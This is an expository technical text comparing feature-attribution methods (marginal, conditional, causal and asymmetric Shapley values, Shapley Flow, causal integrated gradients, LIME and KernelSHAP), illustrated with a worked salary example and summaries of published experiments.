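Defenders of marginal values acknowledge the problem of extrapolation. Rozenfeld (2024), in *On Model Extrapolation in Marginal Shapley Values*, analyses a model in which x₁ is standard normal and x₂ is 1 when x₁ is positive and 0 otherwise. Plotted against x₁, the prediction is a line whose slope changes at zero. If the slope is 1 below zero and 2 above, then f = x₁ + x₁x₂.

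A decision tree could learn the same predictions for every possible case and still differ from the formula for impossible ones, such as x₁ = −2 with x₂ = 1. There the formula gives −4, while a tree that splits first on x₂ gives 0, its prediction for the smallest positive values of x₁. For the possible case x₁ = −2 and x₂ = 0, both models predict −2, which is 2.4 below the average of 0.4. Their marginal shares are nevertheless quite different:

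| | Share of x₁ | Share of x₂ |
|---|---|---|
| Formula | −2.7 | 0.3 |
| Decision tree | −1.5 | −0.9 |

Even the sign of the second share depends on a prediction for a case that can't occur. The conditional shares would be the same for both models, because they use only cases that can occur.

Rozenfeld's remedy is to fill in the absent features from similar people. In data on about 680,000 French motor insurance policies, age is closely related to the bonus-malus score, which reflects a driver's claims history. Very young drivers rarely have the best score because it takes years to earn. Rozenfeld therefore explained each prediction using only drivers of the same age. Compared with the marginal method, this gave the score a larger share of the prediction for older drivers and a smaller share for younger ones.

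This avoids most impossible combinations, but age then gets no share, and each age group starts from a different average prediction. To restore a common starting point, Rozenfeld assumed that age affects the score and gave age the difference between the group's average and the chosen common value. The method therefore needs a causal assumption to avoid extrapolation, although marginal values were supposed to make such assumptions unnecessary.

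*RelShap* (2026) proposes a different compromise for features linked by an exact rule. Suppose the model is αx₁ + βx₂ and x₁ determines x₂, as a postcode determines a region. When x₁ is known, the method fills in the matching x₂. When only x₂ is known, it draws x₁ from the whole dataset, since a region may contain many postcodes. As a result, exactly half of x₂'s marginal share moves to x₁. Drawing x₁ this way can still pair a region with a postcode outside it, so some impossible inputs remain.

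### What the two sides disagree about

The experiments of Aas and colleagues and of Janzing and colleagues can't settle the dispute. Each group's preferred method came out ahead because the group treated the values that method is meant to compute as the truth. Aas and colleagues measured how far other methods were from the exact conditional Shapley values. Janzing and colleagues used linear models and compared methods against each coefficient times the feature's distance from its mean, which is the definition of the marginal value for a linear model.

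*True to the Model or True to the Data?* (2020), whose authors include Lundberg and Lee, argues that marginal values are true to the model, conditional values are true to the data, and neither choice is right in general. Marginal values did better in one of its tests, which measured how much loan applicants could change their predicted risk of default by setting a feature to its mean. This is unsurprising, since marginal values describe the effect of overwriting an input. *Epistemic values in feature importance methods* (2021) objects that being true to the model in this sense separates it from the setting in which people use it, which makes its impact on real populations harder to assess.

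Specifying the question resolves much of the disagreement. Both numbers in the salary example are correct because they measure different things. The parental-income input contributes −1 to the calculation, while knowing parental income contributes 2.4 to guessing the result.

Researchers still disagree about whether a feature that the model doesn't use should ever get credit. The salary model without parental income, 2.6F, predicts 5.2 for our person. The marginal method gives all of it to funding, while the conditional method gives 2.6 to funding and 2.6 to parental income. Sundararajan and Najmi would call the conditional answer misleading, because an auditor could wrongly conclude that the model uses parental income. Frye and colleagues would call the marginal answer misleading, because it doesn't show that the predictions still favour children of rich parents.

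Frye and colleagues are right that a zero marginal share doesn't make a model fair. But a non-zero conditional share doesn't show that a feature influences the predictions, even indirectly. If the model were f = P, the prediction would be 1, and the conditional method would give 0.6 to parental income and 0.4 to school funding. Raising the school's funding would not change this prediction, because the model doesn't use funding and funding doesn't affect the parents' income. The conditional method credits income in the first model and funding in the second because the two are correlated, although only income has an indirect effect. To tell the two cases apart, we need to know which feature causes the other.

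## Giving credit for direct and indirect effects: causal Shapley values

Causal Shapley values use a causal graph to sample the unrevealed features from the interventional distribution. A feature therefore gets credit for its downstream effects, but not for correlation alone.

### Setting features instead of observing them

Heskes, Claassen and colleagues (2020), in *Causal Shapley Values*, keep the Shapley formula and change only the value of a set of features S:

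v(S) = E[f(X) | do(X_S = x_S)].

With a complete causal graph and no hidden common causes, the calculation has four steps:

1. Fix the features in S at the person's values.
2. Go through the remaining features from causes to effects, and draw each one from its distribution given the current values of its parents.
3. Query the model.
4. Repeat many times and average the predictions.

This costs about as much as computing conditional Shapley values, which can be considerably more than marginal ones.

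For the person with P = 1 and F = 2, setting parental income to 1 raises average funding to 2, so v(P) = 3 × 2 − 1 = 5. Setting funding to 2 leaves parental income at its average of 0, so v(F) = 6. With both features set, the prediction is 5. The shares are

- φ_P = ½ (5 − 0) + ½ (5 − 6) = 2
- φ_F = ½ (6 − 0) + ½ (5 − 5) = 3.

The marginal shares were −1 and 6, and the conditional shares were 2.4 and 2.6. For the model f = P, the causal method gives the whole prediction to parental income and nothing to funding, unlike the conditional method.

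### The direct and indirect parts of a share

Setting one more feature has two consequences. The model receives the feature's actual value, and the feature's descendants respond. Heskes and colleagues separate the two by making these changes one after the other. If the features in S are already set and feature i comes next, its contribution splits into

- a direct part, E[f(x_S, x_i, X_rest) | do(x_S)] − E[f(X) | do(x_S)], in which the model receives x_i while the remaining features keep the distribution they had
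- an indirect part, E[f(x_S, x_i, X_rest) | do(x_S, x_i)] − E[f(x_S, x_i, X_rest) | do(x_S)], in which the remaining features respond to x_i.

Averaging over the orders gives the two parts of each share.

| Order | P, direct | P, indirect | F, direct | F, indirect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P first | −1 | 6 | 0 | 0 |
| F first | −1 | 0 | 6 | 0 |
| Average | −1 | 3 | 3 | 0 |

Parental income therefore gets −1 directly and 3 indirectly. The 3 is the average of its indirect effects in the two orders: 6 in the first, and 0 in the second, where funding is already fixed at 2 and income can no longer change it. Funding gets the other 3.

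These parts differ from Pearl's effects. Compared with an average person, this person's parental income has a total effect of 5 on the prediction, and their school funding has an effect of 6. These effects add up to 11 because both include the influence of income through funding. Shapley shares must add up to 5, so they split that influence between the two features.

### The same data under four causal graphs

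Heskes and colleagues compare the methods on a model that uses only one of two correlated features. With the salary numbers, this model is f = 3F, which predicts 6 for the person in the example. The table gives the shares of P and F, in that order, under four explanations of why these features are correlated.

| Why P and F are correlated | Marginal | Conditional | Causal |
|---|---|---|---|
| P causes F | 0 and 6 | 3 and 3 | 3 and 3 |
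| F causes P | 0 and 6 | 3 and 3 | 0 and 6 |
| A hidden variable causes both | 0 and 6 | 3 and 3 | 0 and 6 |
| Each affects the other | 0 and 6 | 3 and 3 | 3 and 3 |

Only the causal shares depend on the explanation, because the other two methods don't use a graph. Heskes and colleagues illustrate the last two rows with obesity and sleep apnoea. Treating a patient's obesity won't change the apnoea if a genetic predisposition causes both, but it will if each condition worsens the other.

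### Counting only the orders that put causes first

An earlier proposal, *Asymmetric Shapley values* (Frye, Rowat and Feige, 2019), changes the orders instead of the value function. It averages only over orders in which every known cause comes before its effects. The shares still add up to the whole gap, because each order on its own divides the whole gap. The only Shapley property lost is symmetry.

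In the salary model, the only remaining order puts parental income first, so parental income gets 5 and funding gets 5 − 5 = 0. For any graduate, parental income gets 5P and funding gets 3U, where U is the part of funding that parental income doesn't explain. The second graduate, with P = 0 and F = 1, has a better-funded school than the parents' income would suggest, so funding gets the whole 3.

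Frye and colleagues used conditional sampling, while Heskes and colleagues combined the same orders with causal sampling. The two versions agree in the salary model, where observing parental income is equivalent to setting it. They differ if a hidden variable causes both features. Either feature can then come first, and for f = 3F the conditional version gives income a credit of 3, although setting income would not change funding.

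Crediting the root cause makes most sense when the features have a clear order in time. Frye and colleagues trained a neural network to detect epileptic seizures from one-second recordings of brain activity, each with 178 time steps. Symmetric Shapley values spread the credit over the whole recording. Asymmetric values fell by a factor of about 100 after the first 25 steps, which shows that the later steps added little once the earlier ones were known. As a check, Frye and colleagues trained a separate classifier on the data up to each time step, and the classifiers' accuracies closely followed the running total of the asymmetric values.

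The method also suits questions about how much a basic characteristic explains when its consequences are counted too. In a model of whether people earned more than $50,000, Frye and colleagues placed age, sex, native country and race before the other eight features. Sex had a fairly small symmetric value but the largest asymmetric one, about 3 percentage points of accuracy, because it helps predict marital status, occupation and working hours.

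Reversing the order serves a different purpose. Frye and colleagues simulated a university that admitted 62% of men and 38% of women only because most women applied to a more competitive department. In a second simulation, men also benefited from referrals that didn't appear in the data. When department came before gender, gender's share was close to zero in the first simulation but not in the second. The analyst still has to decide whether department choice is a legitimate reason for the difference.

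An asymmetric share of zero for funding would mislead a school or ministry deciding on budgets, since raising this person's funding by one unit would still raise the prediction by 3. Which variable counts as the root cause also depends on where the graph begins. If the analyst added grandparents' income as a cause of parents' income, grandparents' income would receive part of the 5.

Asymmetric values can also change abruptly. Heskes and colleagues consider a model that predicts 1 if exactly one of two independent yes-or-no features is present, and 0 otherwise. When the prediction is 1, both methods give each feature ¼. If the analyst adds an arrow of zero strength from the first feature to the second, the asymmetric values jump to 0 and ½, while the causal values stay at ¼.

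### Two days at 13 °C

To compare the methods on real data, Heskes and colleagues trained boosted trees to predict daily bike rentals in Washington, D.C., in 2011 and 2012. The model's seven features were the number of days since January 2011, two variables for the season, and four for the weather. The causal ordering allowed the season to affect the weather, but not the reverse.

They then chose two days in 2012 with similar temperatures and predictions. On 10 October, the temperature was 13 °C and the model predicted 6,117 rentals. On 3 December, it was 13.27 °C and the model predicted 6,241.

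Marginal values were almost the same for both days and gave nearly all the credit to temperature. Asymmetric values put most of the emphasis on the season. Causal values credited both season and temperature, and differed between the two days.

A simplified model with invented numbers shows where the differences come from. Suppose predicted rentals rise by 100 per degree and depend on nothing else. The average temperature is 15 °C over the year, 17 °C in October and 6 °C in December. On a 13 °C day in either month, the prediction is 200 below the yearly average.

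| | October: season | October: temperature | December: season | December: temperature |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marginal | 0 | −200 | 0 | −200 |
| Causal | 100 | −300 | −450 | 250 |
| Asymmetric | 200 | −400 | −900 | 700 |

A temperature of 13 °C is cool for October and warm for December. The marginal shares don't reflect this, because they compare each day with the whole year. The asymmetric shares compare the temperature only with what is normal for the season, and the causal shares are halfway between the marginal and asymmetric shares.

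Heskes and colleagues consider the causal explanation the most natural. They cite psychological theories that people explain an event by comparing it with what is normal and judge causes by imagining several scenarios. But they also cite research suggesting that people mostly blame the root cause when events follow one another in time, which would favour the asymmetric values. The experiment can't settle the matter because it didn't measure which explanation people find helpful, and Heskes and colleagues call for user studies.

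A robotics experiment has the same limitation. Remman, Strümke and Lekkas (2021), in *Causal versus Marginal Shapley Values for Robotic Lever Manipulation*, explained a neural network that controlled a robot arm as it moved a lever. When the arm was pushing the lever, marginal values gave more credit to the distances between the gripper and the lever, while causal values gave more to the joint angles, which determine the gripper's position. The researchers found the causal explanation more intuitive because the network controls the joints, but they examined only a few moments and relied on their own judgement.

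### Giving credit to arrows

Wang, Wiens and Lundberg (2020), in *Shapley Flow*, object that causal Shapley values split a feature's credit between it and its own effects. A feature can therefore lose importance just because the analyst adds one of its effects to the graph. Asymmetric values, by contrast, can give no credit to a feature that the model directly depends on. Shapley Flow avoids both problems by giving credit to the arrows of the graph instead of the features.

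The method compares the person with a background case, such as an average person with P = 0 and F = 0. At first, every arrow carries the background value of the feature it comes from. The algorithm then follows the arrows from the root causes towards the prediction, updating the features as it goes. Each time it reaches the prediction, it credits the resulting change in the prediction to every arrow on the path it just followed. It repeats this process, exploring the arrows in different orders, and averages the results.

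With the noise U included as a root cause of funding, the salary model has four arrows:

| Arrow | Credit |
|---|---|
| P → prediction | −1 |
| P → F | 6 |
| U → F | 0 |
| F → prediction | 6 |

The credit entering funding equals the credit leaving it. The arrows that end at the prediction carry the marginal shares, −1 and 6. The arrows that leave the root causes carry the asymmetric shares, a total of 5 from P and 0 from U. Each group adds up to 5. Adding the credit leaving P to the credit leaving F, however, gives 11, because this counts the influence of income through funding twice.

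Wang and colleagues tested the method on linear models, for which they could calculate the true direct and indirect effects. One model used 18 measurements from a nutrition survey of 9,932 people. The table shows the average error for each method.

| | Direct effects | Indirect effects |
|---|---|---|
| Marginal | 0.0 | 0.8 |
| Conditional | 1.3 | 0.9 |
| Asymmetric | 1.5 | 0.6 |
| Shapley Flow | 0.0 | 0.0 |

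Shapley Flow had an advantage in this test because the other methods give each feature a single number, which can't match two different effects. The test also left out causal Shapley values, which would have been a natural comparison because they can be split into direct and indirect parts.

A non-linear survival model fitted to the same survey gives a more informative example. For one 40-year-old, compared with a background case aged 35, the marginal method gave age 0.1 and the asymmetric one gave it 0.16, meaning that age raised the predicted risk. The conditional method gave it −0.26, as if being older lowered the risk. This person's magnesium level was typical of someone older than 40, so in orders that revealed magnesium first, learning the person's real age lowered the expected risk.

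For non-linear models, Wang and colleagues averaged over 10,000 sampled orders per explanation. The method also requires a complete causal graph, and they call their own graph for the survey an oversimplification.

### Intervening on one arrow at a time

*Feature Attribution in Directed Acyclic Graphs Using Edge Intervention* (Sun, Liu and colleagues, June 2026) also works with arrows, but its feature shares add up to the usual gap. The method sets what a single arrow transmits. For example, it can pass this person's parental income to school funding while the model still receives a random parental income. It then applies the Shapley formula to arrows, using only orders in which the arrows into a feature come before the arrows out of it. A feature's share is the total for its outgoing arrows.

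In the salary model, the arrow from income to funding gets 6, the arrow from income to the prediction gets −1, and the arrow from funding to the prediction gets 0. Income's share is therefore 5 and funding's is 0, the same as under the asymmetric method. Sun and colleagues' worked example, with the model max(X₁, X₂), also gives the same shares as the asymmetric method, although they contrast it only with symmetric causal values.

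The methods differ when the features interact. Suppose the prediction is P × F and a graduate has P = 1 and F = 3. The prediction is 3 and the average is 2, which leaves a gap of 1 to explain. The asymmetric method gives 0 to income and 1 to funding. It always sets income first, so income gets no credit for increasing the effect of this graduate's unusually good funding. The edge method includes an order in which the model receives the actual funding before the actual income, and gives ⅓ to income and ⅔ to funding.

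Sun and colleagues tested their method on simulated data, census records and US wage data. For neural networks, the average errors were:

| | Simulated | Census | Wages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Edge intervention | 6.84 | 0.12 | 0.08 |
| Marginal | 19.80 | 0.29 | 0.27 |
| Conditional | 31.02 | 0.61 | 2.44 |
| Causal | 58.75 | 0.21 | 0.52 |
| Asymmetric | 78.92 | 0.63 | 1.76 |

The researchers measured these errors against a benchmark they designed. They split each feature with several outgoing arrows into copies with one arrow each, applied the asymmetric causal method to the copies, and added up the results. This procedure is close to the edge method's own definition of a fair share, so the low errors mainly show that the method computes what it is meant to compute.

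Explaining one prediction for a dataset with 100 features and 200 arrows took 57.5 seconds on a large server, with 128 sampled orders run in parallel. Two independent runs differed by about 5%.

Sun and colleagues excluded Shapley Flow from the experiments because, in their view, it gives intermediate features no credit for their independent variation. But Wang and colleagues had added a noise variable for each feature, like U in the salary model, specifically to give that credit.

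### Scaling up to thousands of genes

Methods that sample orders become too slow for models with thousands of features. In October 2026, *Causal Integrated Gradients* presented a faster alternative based on integrated gradients, an existing method for neural networks. Integrated gradients moves all the inputs in small steps from a baseline to the case being explained. At each step, it multiplies each input's movement by the slope of the prediction with respect to that input and adds the result to that input's share.

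The causal version splits the change in each feature into a part that its parents explain and a remainder, and it credits the explained part to the parents. The analyst estimates the explained part by fitting a simple model that predicts each feature from its parents. In the salary model, moving from (0, 0) to (1, 2) changes the prediction by −1 through the income input and by 3 × 2 = 6 through the funding input. Parental income explains all of the change in funding, so income again gets −1 + 6 = 5 and funding gets 0.

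The method usually takes 100 steps per explanation. In the worst case, its running time grows with the square of the number of features, while computing exact Shapley values takes twice as long with each extra feature. But it needs the model's gradients, so it doesn't work on black boxes or ordinary decision trees.

The paper reports three experiments:

- In simulations with 100 to 1,000 features, the method ranked root causes almost exactly by their true total effects. Causal Shapley values came close but took hours instead of minutes.
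- In simulated gene activity with about 2,400 genes per dataset, it was the best of the tested methods at finding the genes that drove the simulation. Explaining the test set of up to 3,000 cells took about 29 minutes, including 21 minutes to model the genes.
- In blood cells treated with interferon-β, with 6,941 genes, its enrichment score for regulators that responded to the treatment was two to three times as high as those of two methods that ignore the graph. The calculation took 3.8 hours for 5,090 cells.

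The first comparison favoured the new method. It used the total effect as its benchmark, which causal Shapley values deliberately divide between causes and their effects, and it sampled at most ten orders for the Shapley calculation. In the interferon experiment, the two other methods were better at finding the genes whose activity changed most. A biologist might prefer the causal ranking when looking for the start of a process rather than the most visible changes. The paper warns that the method can undervalue intermediate features and isn't suitable for debugging a model.

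### Credit for a feature the model never reads

All of these causal methods can give credit to a feature that isn't an input to the model. For example, the salary model 2.6F doesn't use parental income, but causal Shapley values still divide its prediction of 5.2 equally between parental income and funding, as conditional Shapley values do. The asymmetric method gives all 5.2 to parental income.

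In *On Shapley Credit Allocation for Interpretability*, Basu (2020) defends giving credit for indirect effects by distinguishing "Why did my model predict a person has cancer?" from "What caused my model to predict a person has cancer?" Suppose a gene makes people more likely to smoke, and a model predicts lung cancer from smoking alone. Marginal Shapley values give the gene zero credit, which answers the first question. But the gene is part of why the person smokes, so an answer to the second question should include it. Wang and colleagues make a similar point with a model that predicts whether a pavement is slippery from whether the sprinkler is on and whether the pavement is wet. Changing the season would change the prediction, even though the season doesn't directly influence it.

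The main objection, following Janzing and colleagues, is that an explanation of an algorithm should describe the algorithm. An engineer who saw 2.6 for parental income might look for a fault in an input the model doesn't have. The shares also have a fixed total, so crediting parental income reduces the credit for funding. Replacing this person's funding with the average would lower the prediction by 5.2, but funding's causal share is only half that. Basu acknowledges that adding the parents' genes to the graph would change the shares of the person's own gene and of smoking, even though the model would stay the same.

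These drawbacks seem worth accepting when auditing for discrimination, because a zero for parental income would hide its indirect influence, but not when debugging the model. Reporting the direct and indirect parts of each share separately prevents most of the confusion. Parental income then has a direct part of 0, which the auditor can confirm by checking the model's inputs, and an indirect part of 2.6, which is only as reliable as the causal graph.

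*shapr* (2025) describes an R and Python package that calculates causal and asymmetric Shapley values. The user must supply a causal ordering of the features, which can be partial. For causal values, the user must also state which groups of features have hidden common causes.

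## Fitting a simple model nearby: LIME and how it compares

LIME, short for "local interpretable model-agnostic explanations", fits a simple model, called a local surrogate, to a complex model's predictions around a single case. The surrogate's coefficients are the explanation.

### A short rule for one case

Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) introduced LIME in *Why Should I Trust You?* with two arguments. A model that is too complicated to describe as a whole may still be almost linear near one case. People can also understand a linear rule if it has a handful of terms rather than hundreds. For example, a doctor could learn that sneezing and headache raised a model's prediction of flu and the absence of fatigue lowered it, and compare this with medical knowledge.

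In one example, Ribeiro and colleagues applied LIME to a classifier that separated online posts about Christianity from posts about atheism. It classified about 94% of held-out posts correctly. In LIME's explanation for one post, the most important words included "Posting", "Host" and "Re", which have nothing to do with religion. "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training posts, and 99% of those were about atheism. The held-out posts had the same pattern, so accuracy on them didn't reveal the problem.

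### The objective and the algorithm

LIME chooses the surrogate g that minimizes

Σ π(z) × [f(z) − g(z′)]² + Ω(g),

where the sum runs over artificial cases z. The surrogate receives a simplified version of each case, z′, such as a list of which words are present. The weight π(z) is larger for cases closer to the one being explained, and Ω(g) is a penalty for complexity.

Ribeiro and colleagues set the weight to exp(−D²/σ²), where D is the distance from the explained case and σ is the kernel width. They allowed the surrogate at most K features, often 10. Finding the best K features takes too long, so they selected K features with the lasso, a regression that sets many coefficients to zero. They then fitted an ordinary regression using only those features.

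Garreau and von Luxburg (2020), in *Looking Deeper into Tabular LIME*, describe how the standard software handles a table of numbers:

1. Split each feature's range into four bins at the quartiles of the training data.
2. Create 5,000 artificial cases. For each feature separately, pick a bin at random and draw a value from a normal distribution cut off at the bin's edges.
3. Query the model on the artificial cases.
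4. Replace each value with 1 if it lies in the same bin as the explained case's value, and with 0 if it doesn't.
5. Give each artificial case the weight exp(−m/(2ν²)), where m is the number of features that lie in a different bin and ν is the kernel width.
6. Fit a weighted linear regression that predicts the model's output from the 0s and 1s, with a small penalty on large coefficients.

The bins allow statements such as "school funding above 1.5 raises the predicted salary". Users can switch the binning off so that the regression uses the feature values themselves.

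The default kernel width, set in LIME's source file *lime tabular*, is 0.75 times the square root of the number of features, or 1.06 for two features and 2.37 for ten. *Evaluating Local Explainability Metrics for Machine Learning Models on Tabular Data* (2026) instead used a width of 0.1 and only 200 artificial cases.

Keeping fewer features makes the explanation shorter but less complete. If a user limited the explanation of the salary model to one feature, LIME would keep school funding and omit the negative effect of parental income.

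Ribeiro and colleagues recognized that a linear surrogate may fail if the model is strongly curved even near the case. The simplified features can also be too crude to explain a prediction. For instance, if a model classifies sepia-toned photos as retro, no list of important image patches can explain why.

### How the kernel width can reverse an explanation

For a curved model, the kernel width can determine the sign of the coefficient. An example is the one-feature model f(x) = x³ − 2x, with its prediction explained at x = 0. As x increases, the prediction falls around zero but rises when x is below about −0.8 or above about 0.8. In this example, LIME runs without binning or a penalty and samples five inputs, with weights exp(−x²/σ²).

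| x | Prediction | Weight at width 1 | Weight at width 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| −2 | −4 | 0.0183 | 0.3679 |
| −1 | 1 | 0.3679 | 0.7788 |
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | −1 | 0.3679 | 0.7788 |
| 2 | 4 | 0.0183 | 0.3679 |

The inputs and weights are symmetric around zero, so the slope of the best-fitting line is

Σ (weight × x × prediction) / Σ (weight × x²).

- At width 1, the slope is −0.443 / 0.882 = −0.50.
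- At width 2, the slope is 4.329 / 4.501 = 0.96.

The feature appears to lower the prediction with the narrow kernel and raise it with the wide one. The model's exact slope at zero is −2, which LIME's estimate would approach with a narrower kernel and more closely spaced samples. The positive slope is also a fair summary of the model between −2 and 2. But someone who sees only one coefficient can't tell which neighbourhood it describes.

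In *LIME and Neighborhood*, Kopper considers the choice of neighbourhood especially critical for tabular data. *Enhancing LIME using Neural Decision Trees* (2026) also lists the kernel width among the settings that are hard to tune. Its method replaces the linear surrogate with a more flexible tree-based one, which can follow some of the model's curves but is harder to read than a short list of coefficients.

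Garreau and von Luxburg found the same reversal with the standard software. They trained a kernel regression, a smooth non-linear model, on wine data and explained one prediction at many widths. As the width varied, one of the first four coefficients changed sign. They recommend a large width, because very small widths push every coefficient towards zero. But at a very large width all the artificial cases count almost equally, which undermines the original argument that the model is simple close to the case.

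### What LIME recovers from a linear model

A linear model is a good test of LIME because its coefficients already explain its predictions. In *Explaining the Explainer*, Garreau and von Luxburg (2020) analysed a simplified version of LIME that weights artificial cases by their actual distance from the case being explained. They proved that, for a linear model, each LIME coefficient is on average the model's own coefficient times a constant. LIME therefore gives features that the model doesn't use a coefficient of zero, apart from sampling noise.

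However, the constant differs between features. In one experiment, the model was 10x₁ − 10x₂ and did not use eight other features. At width 1, LIME gave x₁ and x₂ coefficients of about 11.4 and −4.1, although the two features matter equally. At width 0.53, the coefficient of x₂ vanished.

Their second analysis covered the algorithm as the software implements it. The kernel width then makes no difference for a linear model, provided there are enough artificial cases. Each LIME coefficient is

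model's coefficient × (average sampled value in the case's bin − average sampled value in the other bins).

For the salary model with normally distributed features, this formula gives coefficients quite different from the model's own −1 and 3. The person with P = 1 and F = 2 is in the top quarter for both features. Sampled parental incomes average about 1.38 in the top bin and −0.46 in the other three, a difference of 1.84, so the coefficient for parental income is −1 × 1.84 ≈ −1.8. The averages for funding are 3.08 and −1.03, a difference of 4.11, so its coefficient is 3 × 4.11 ≈ 12.3.

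A graduate with P = 2 and F = 4 has a predicted salary of 10 instead of 5, but falls into the same two bins. LIME therefore gives both graduates the same explanation, apart from sampling noise. The surrogate can't match both predictions, so its coefficients and constant don't in general add up to the prediction it is meant to explain.

Binning can also make LIME miss a relevant feature. Garreau and von Luxburg used LIME to explain a linear model with ten evenly distributed features, for a case near the middle of each feature's range. With four bins per feature, the coefficients were clearly non-zero. With five, the case fell in the middle bin for every feature, where the average value equals the average of the other bins, so all ten coefficients dropped to nearly zero.

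They regard this as a flaw, and it is one for anyone who interprets the coefficients as slopes. But a binned coefficient is a comparison with other values of the feature, and in a linear model the marginal Shapley value of a feature at its average is also zero. The dependence on the number of bins is harder to defend. With four bins there is no middle bin, so parental income gets a coefficient of about −0.4 just above the median and 0.4 just below it, although the two incomes are almost identical.

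### From LIME to Shapley values

Lundberg and Lee showed that LIME's regression produces Shapley values if the weights are right. The inputs to this regression are 1 for each known feature and 0 for each absent one. Its target is v(S), the expected prediction when only the features in S are known. The surrogate is a constant φ₀ plus one number φᵢ for each known feature, and there is no penalty. The weight of a set S is

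(d − 1) / [C(d, |S|) × |S| × (d − |S|)],

where d is the number of features and C(d, |S|) is the number of sets of the same size as S.

For the empty set and the full set, the formula divides by zero. Lundberg and Lee treat these weights as infinite, so the surrogate must match both values exactly. The constant φ₀ then equals the average prediction, and the other numbers add up to the explained prediction minus the average.

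In the salary model, the two sets with one feature each have a weight of ½. The exact matches require φ₀ = 0 and φ_P + φ_F = 5. With conditional filling, v(P) = 5 and v(F) = 5.2, so the regression minimizes

½ (5 − φ_P)² + ½ (5.2 − φ_F)².

The solution is φ_P = 2.4 and φ_F = 2.6, the conditional Shapley values. With marginal filling, v(P) = −1 and v(F) = 6, and the solution is φ_P = −1 and φ_F = 6, with no error. The regression only calculates Shapley values, so the analyst still has to choose a distribution for the absent features.

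Lundberg and Lee called the method KernelSHAP. Janzing and colleagues trace the least-squares formula to 1988 work on game theory by Charnes and colleagues. *Improving KernelSHAP* (2020) describes the result as an additive summary of v, which is useful even when v is not additive. When there are many features, the software fits the regression to a sample of the possible sets.

Shapley weights are largest for sets of features that are nearly empty or nearly full, while LIME's weights are largest for the full set and fall with each absent feature. With four features, for example, the Shapley weight is 0.25 for sets of one or three and 0.125 for sets of two. *An unexpected unity among methods for interpreting model predictions* (2016) found that this difference changes how the surrogate divides non-linear effects among the features.

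For example, suppose v is 1 when both of two features are known and 0 otherwise. KernelSHAP gives each feature ½, and these add up to 1. With LIME's default width, no penalty and each of the four sets sampled equally often, the regression gives 0.61 to each feature and −0.37 to the constant. These add up to 0.85, although the value being explained is 1.

### A comparison on census data

Patel (2026), in *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations*, tested how KernelSHAP and LIME explanations change when a feature is recorded more coarsely. A random forest predicted whether people in US census data earned more than $50,000. Patel left the forest unchanged but rounded each age to the midpoint of a bin before giving it to the forest. Patel explained the predictions for 120 people, with LIME's own binning switched off.

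Both methods rely on random sampling, so their results change slightly from run to run. The table shows how much the number for age typically changes when the ages are rounded, divided by how much it typically changes between two runs on the original ages.

| Bins for age | KernelSHAP | LIME |
|---|---|---|
| 3 of equal width | 59.4 | 3.2 |
| 5 of equal width | 9.1 | 0.6 |
| 10 of equal width | 3.4 | 0.06 |
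| 3 with equal numbers of people | 17.0 | 1.2 |
| 5 with equal numbers of people | 9.9 | 1.0 |
| 10 with equal numbers of people | 2.4 | 0.1 |

KernelSHAP's response to rounding exceeded its own noise in all six settings, while LIME's did so in only two. A response-to-noise ratio below 1 means that someone comparing two separate runs of LIME couldn't distinguish the effect of rounding from noise. It doesn't mean that rounding had no effect, because Patel used the same random samples before and after rounding.

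Rounding hardly changed the forest's predictions, altering the predicted class for at most 5.8% of the 120 people. The three most important features usually stayed the same. A user who wants only a shortlist of features would notice little difference, but one who quotes the exact contribution of age could report a different number because of a routine choice in preparing the data.

On a common scale, KernelSHAP's response was 3 to 14 times as large as LIME's. LIME's results also varied 2.5 to 4.6 times as much between repeated runs, so its weaker response doesn't make it more reliable. Patel suggests two reasons for the weaker response. First, Shapley values must add up to the gap, so any change in the prediction has to appear in some feature's share, whereas LIME's constant can absorb it. Second, LIME fits a straight line across several age bins, which smooths out the steps between them.

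The surrogate was a rough approximation, with a median R² of 0.545, accounting for about 55% of the weighted variation in the forest's predictions. The methods also used different amounts of sampling. KernelSHAP used 1,500 sets of features, each combined with 40 people from the training data, while LIME used 5,000 artificial cases.

### Causal variants of LIME

LIME draws each feature independently, so its artificial cases don't reflect correlations in the data. In the salary model, it would pair high parental income with poor school funding as often as with good funding. Karimi argues that LIME therefore ignores the causal graph behind the features, and that its surrogate can describe arbitrary behaviour on unrealistic inputs.

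Several variants are meant to make the artificial cases more realistic. *Causality-Aware Local Interpretable Model-Agnostic Explanations* (2022) adds causal relations among the features to the sampling, and reports that the resulting surrogates match the model more closely. It also describes KLIME, which avoids artificial cases by dividing the training data into clusters and fitting a surrogate in each. *Which LIME should I trust?* (2025), a survey of variants, includes gLIME, which presents its explanation as a graph of related features. The graph has no arrows, so it can't show which feature affects which.

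More realistic sampling reduces extrapolation, but doesn't by itself reveal indirect effects. The surrogate's coefficient for parental income describes how its prediction changes when income changes and its other features stay fixed. If the surrogate includes both features of the salary model, it recovers the coefficients −1 and 3 whether the samples are realistic or independent.

With realistic samples, the result changes if the surrogate leaves a feature out. A surrogate with only one feature would have the same slope as that feature's marginal plot, which is 5 for parental income or 2.6 for funding. With independent sampling, the slopes would stay at −1 and 3. Anyone who combines realistic sampling with a short list of features therefore needs to check whether a coefficient includes the influence of omitted features.

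### The methods side by side

The next table compares LIME with the main methods from the earlier sections. "Adds up" means the features' numbers sum to the difference between one prediction and the average prediction.

| Method | Other features | Realism of inputs | Scope | Adds up? | Indirect effects |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Partial dependence, ICE | Keep recorded values | Often poor when features are correlated | Whole dataset; one case for ICE | No | Excluded |
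| ALE | Keep recorded values over a short interval | Mostly good | Whole dataset | No | Excluded |
| Total causal dependence | Respond according to the graph | Good for descendants, if the graph is right | Whole dataset or one case | No | Included |
| LIME | Vary independently | Often poor when features are correlated | One case | Not in general | Excluded |
| Marginal Shapley | Drawn from the whole dataset | Often poor when features are correlated | One case | Yes | Excluded |
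| Conditional Shapley | Drawn from cases with the same known values | Good, if the estimate is accurate | One case | Yes | Mixed with other correlations |
| Causal Shapley | Respond according to the graph | Good for descendants, if the graph is right | One case | Yes | Included |

Marginal Shapley values at least keep the absent features correlated with one another, whereas LIME breaks every correlation.

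Ribeiro and colleagues also proposed SP-LIME, which gives a broader view of a model by selecting a small set of cases whose local explanations a person can inspect. It scores each feature's importance from its coefficients across all the explanations. It then adds one case at a time, choosing the one whose explanation adds new features with the highest total importance. This greedy procedure guarantees at least 63% of the best possible coverage. The result is a set of examples rather than the single average curve of a partial dependence plot.

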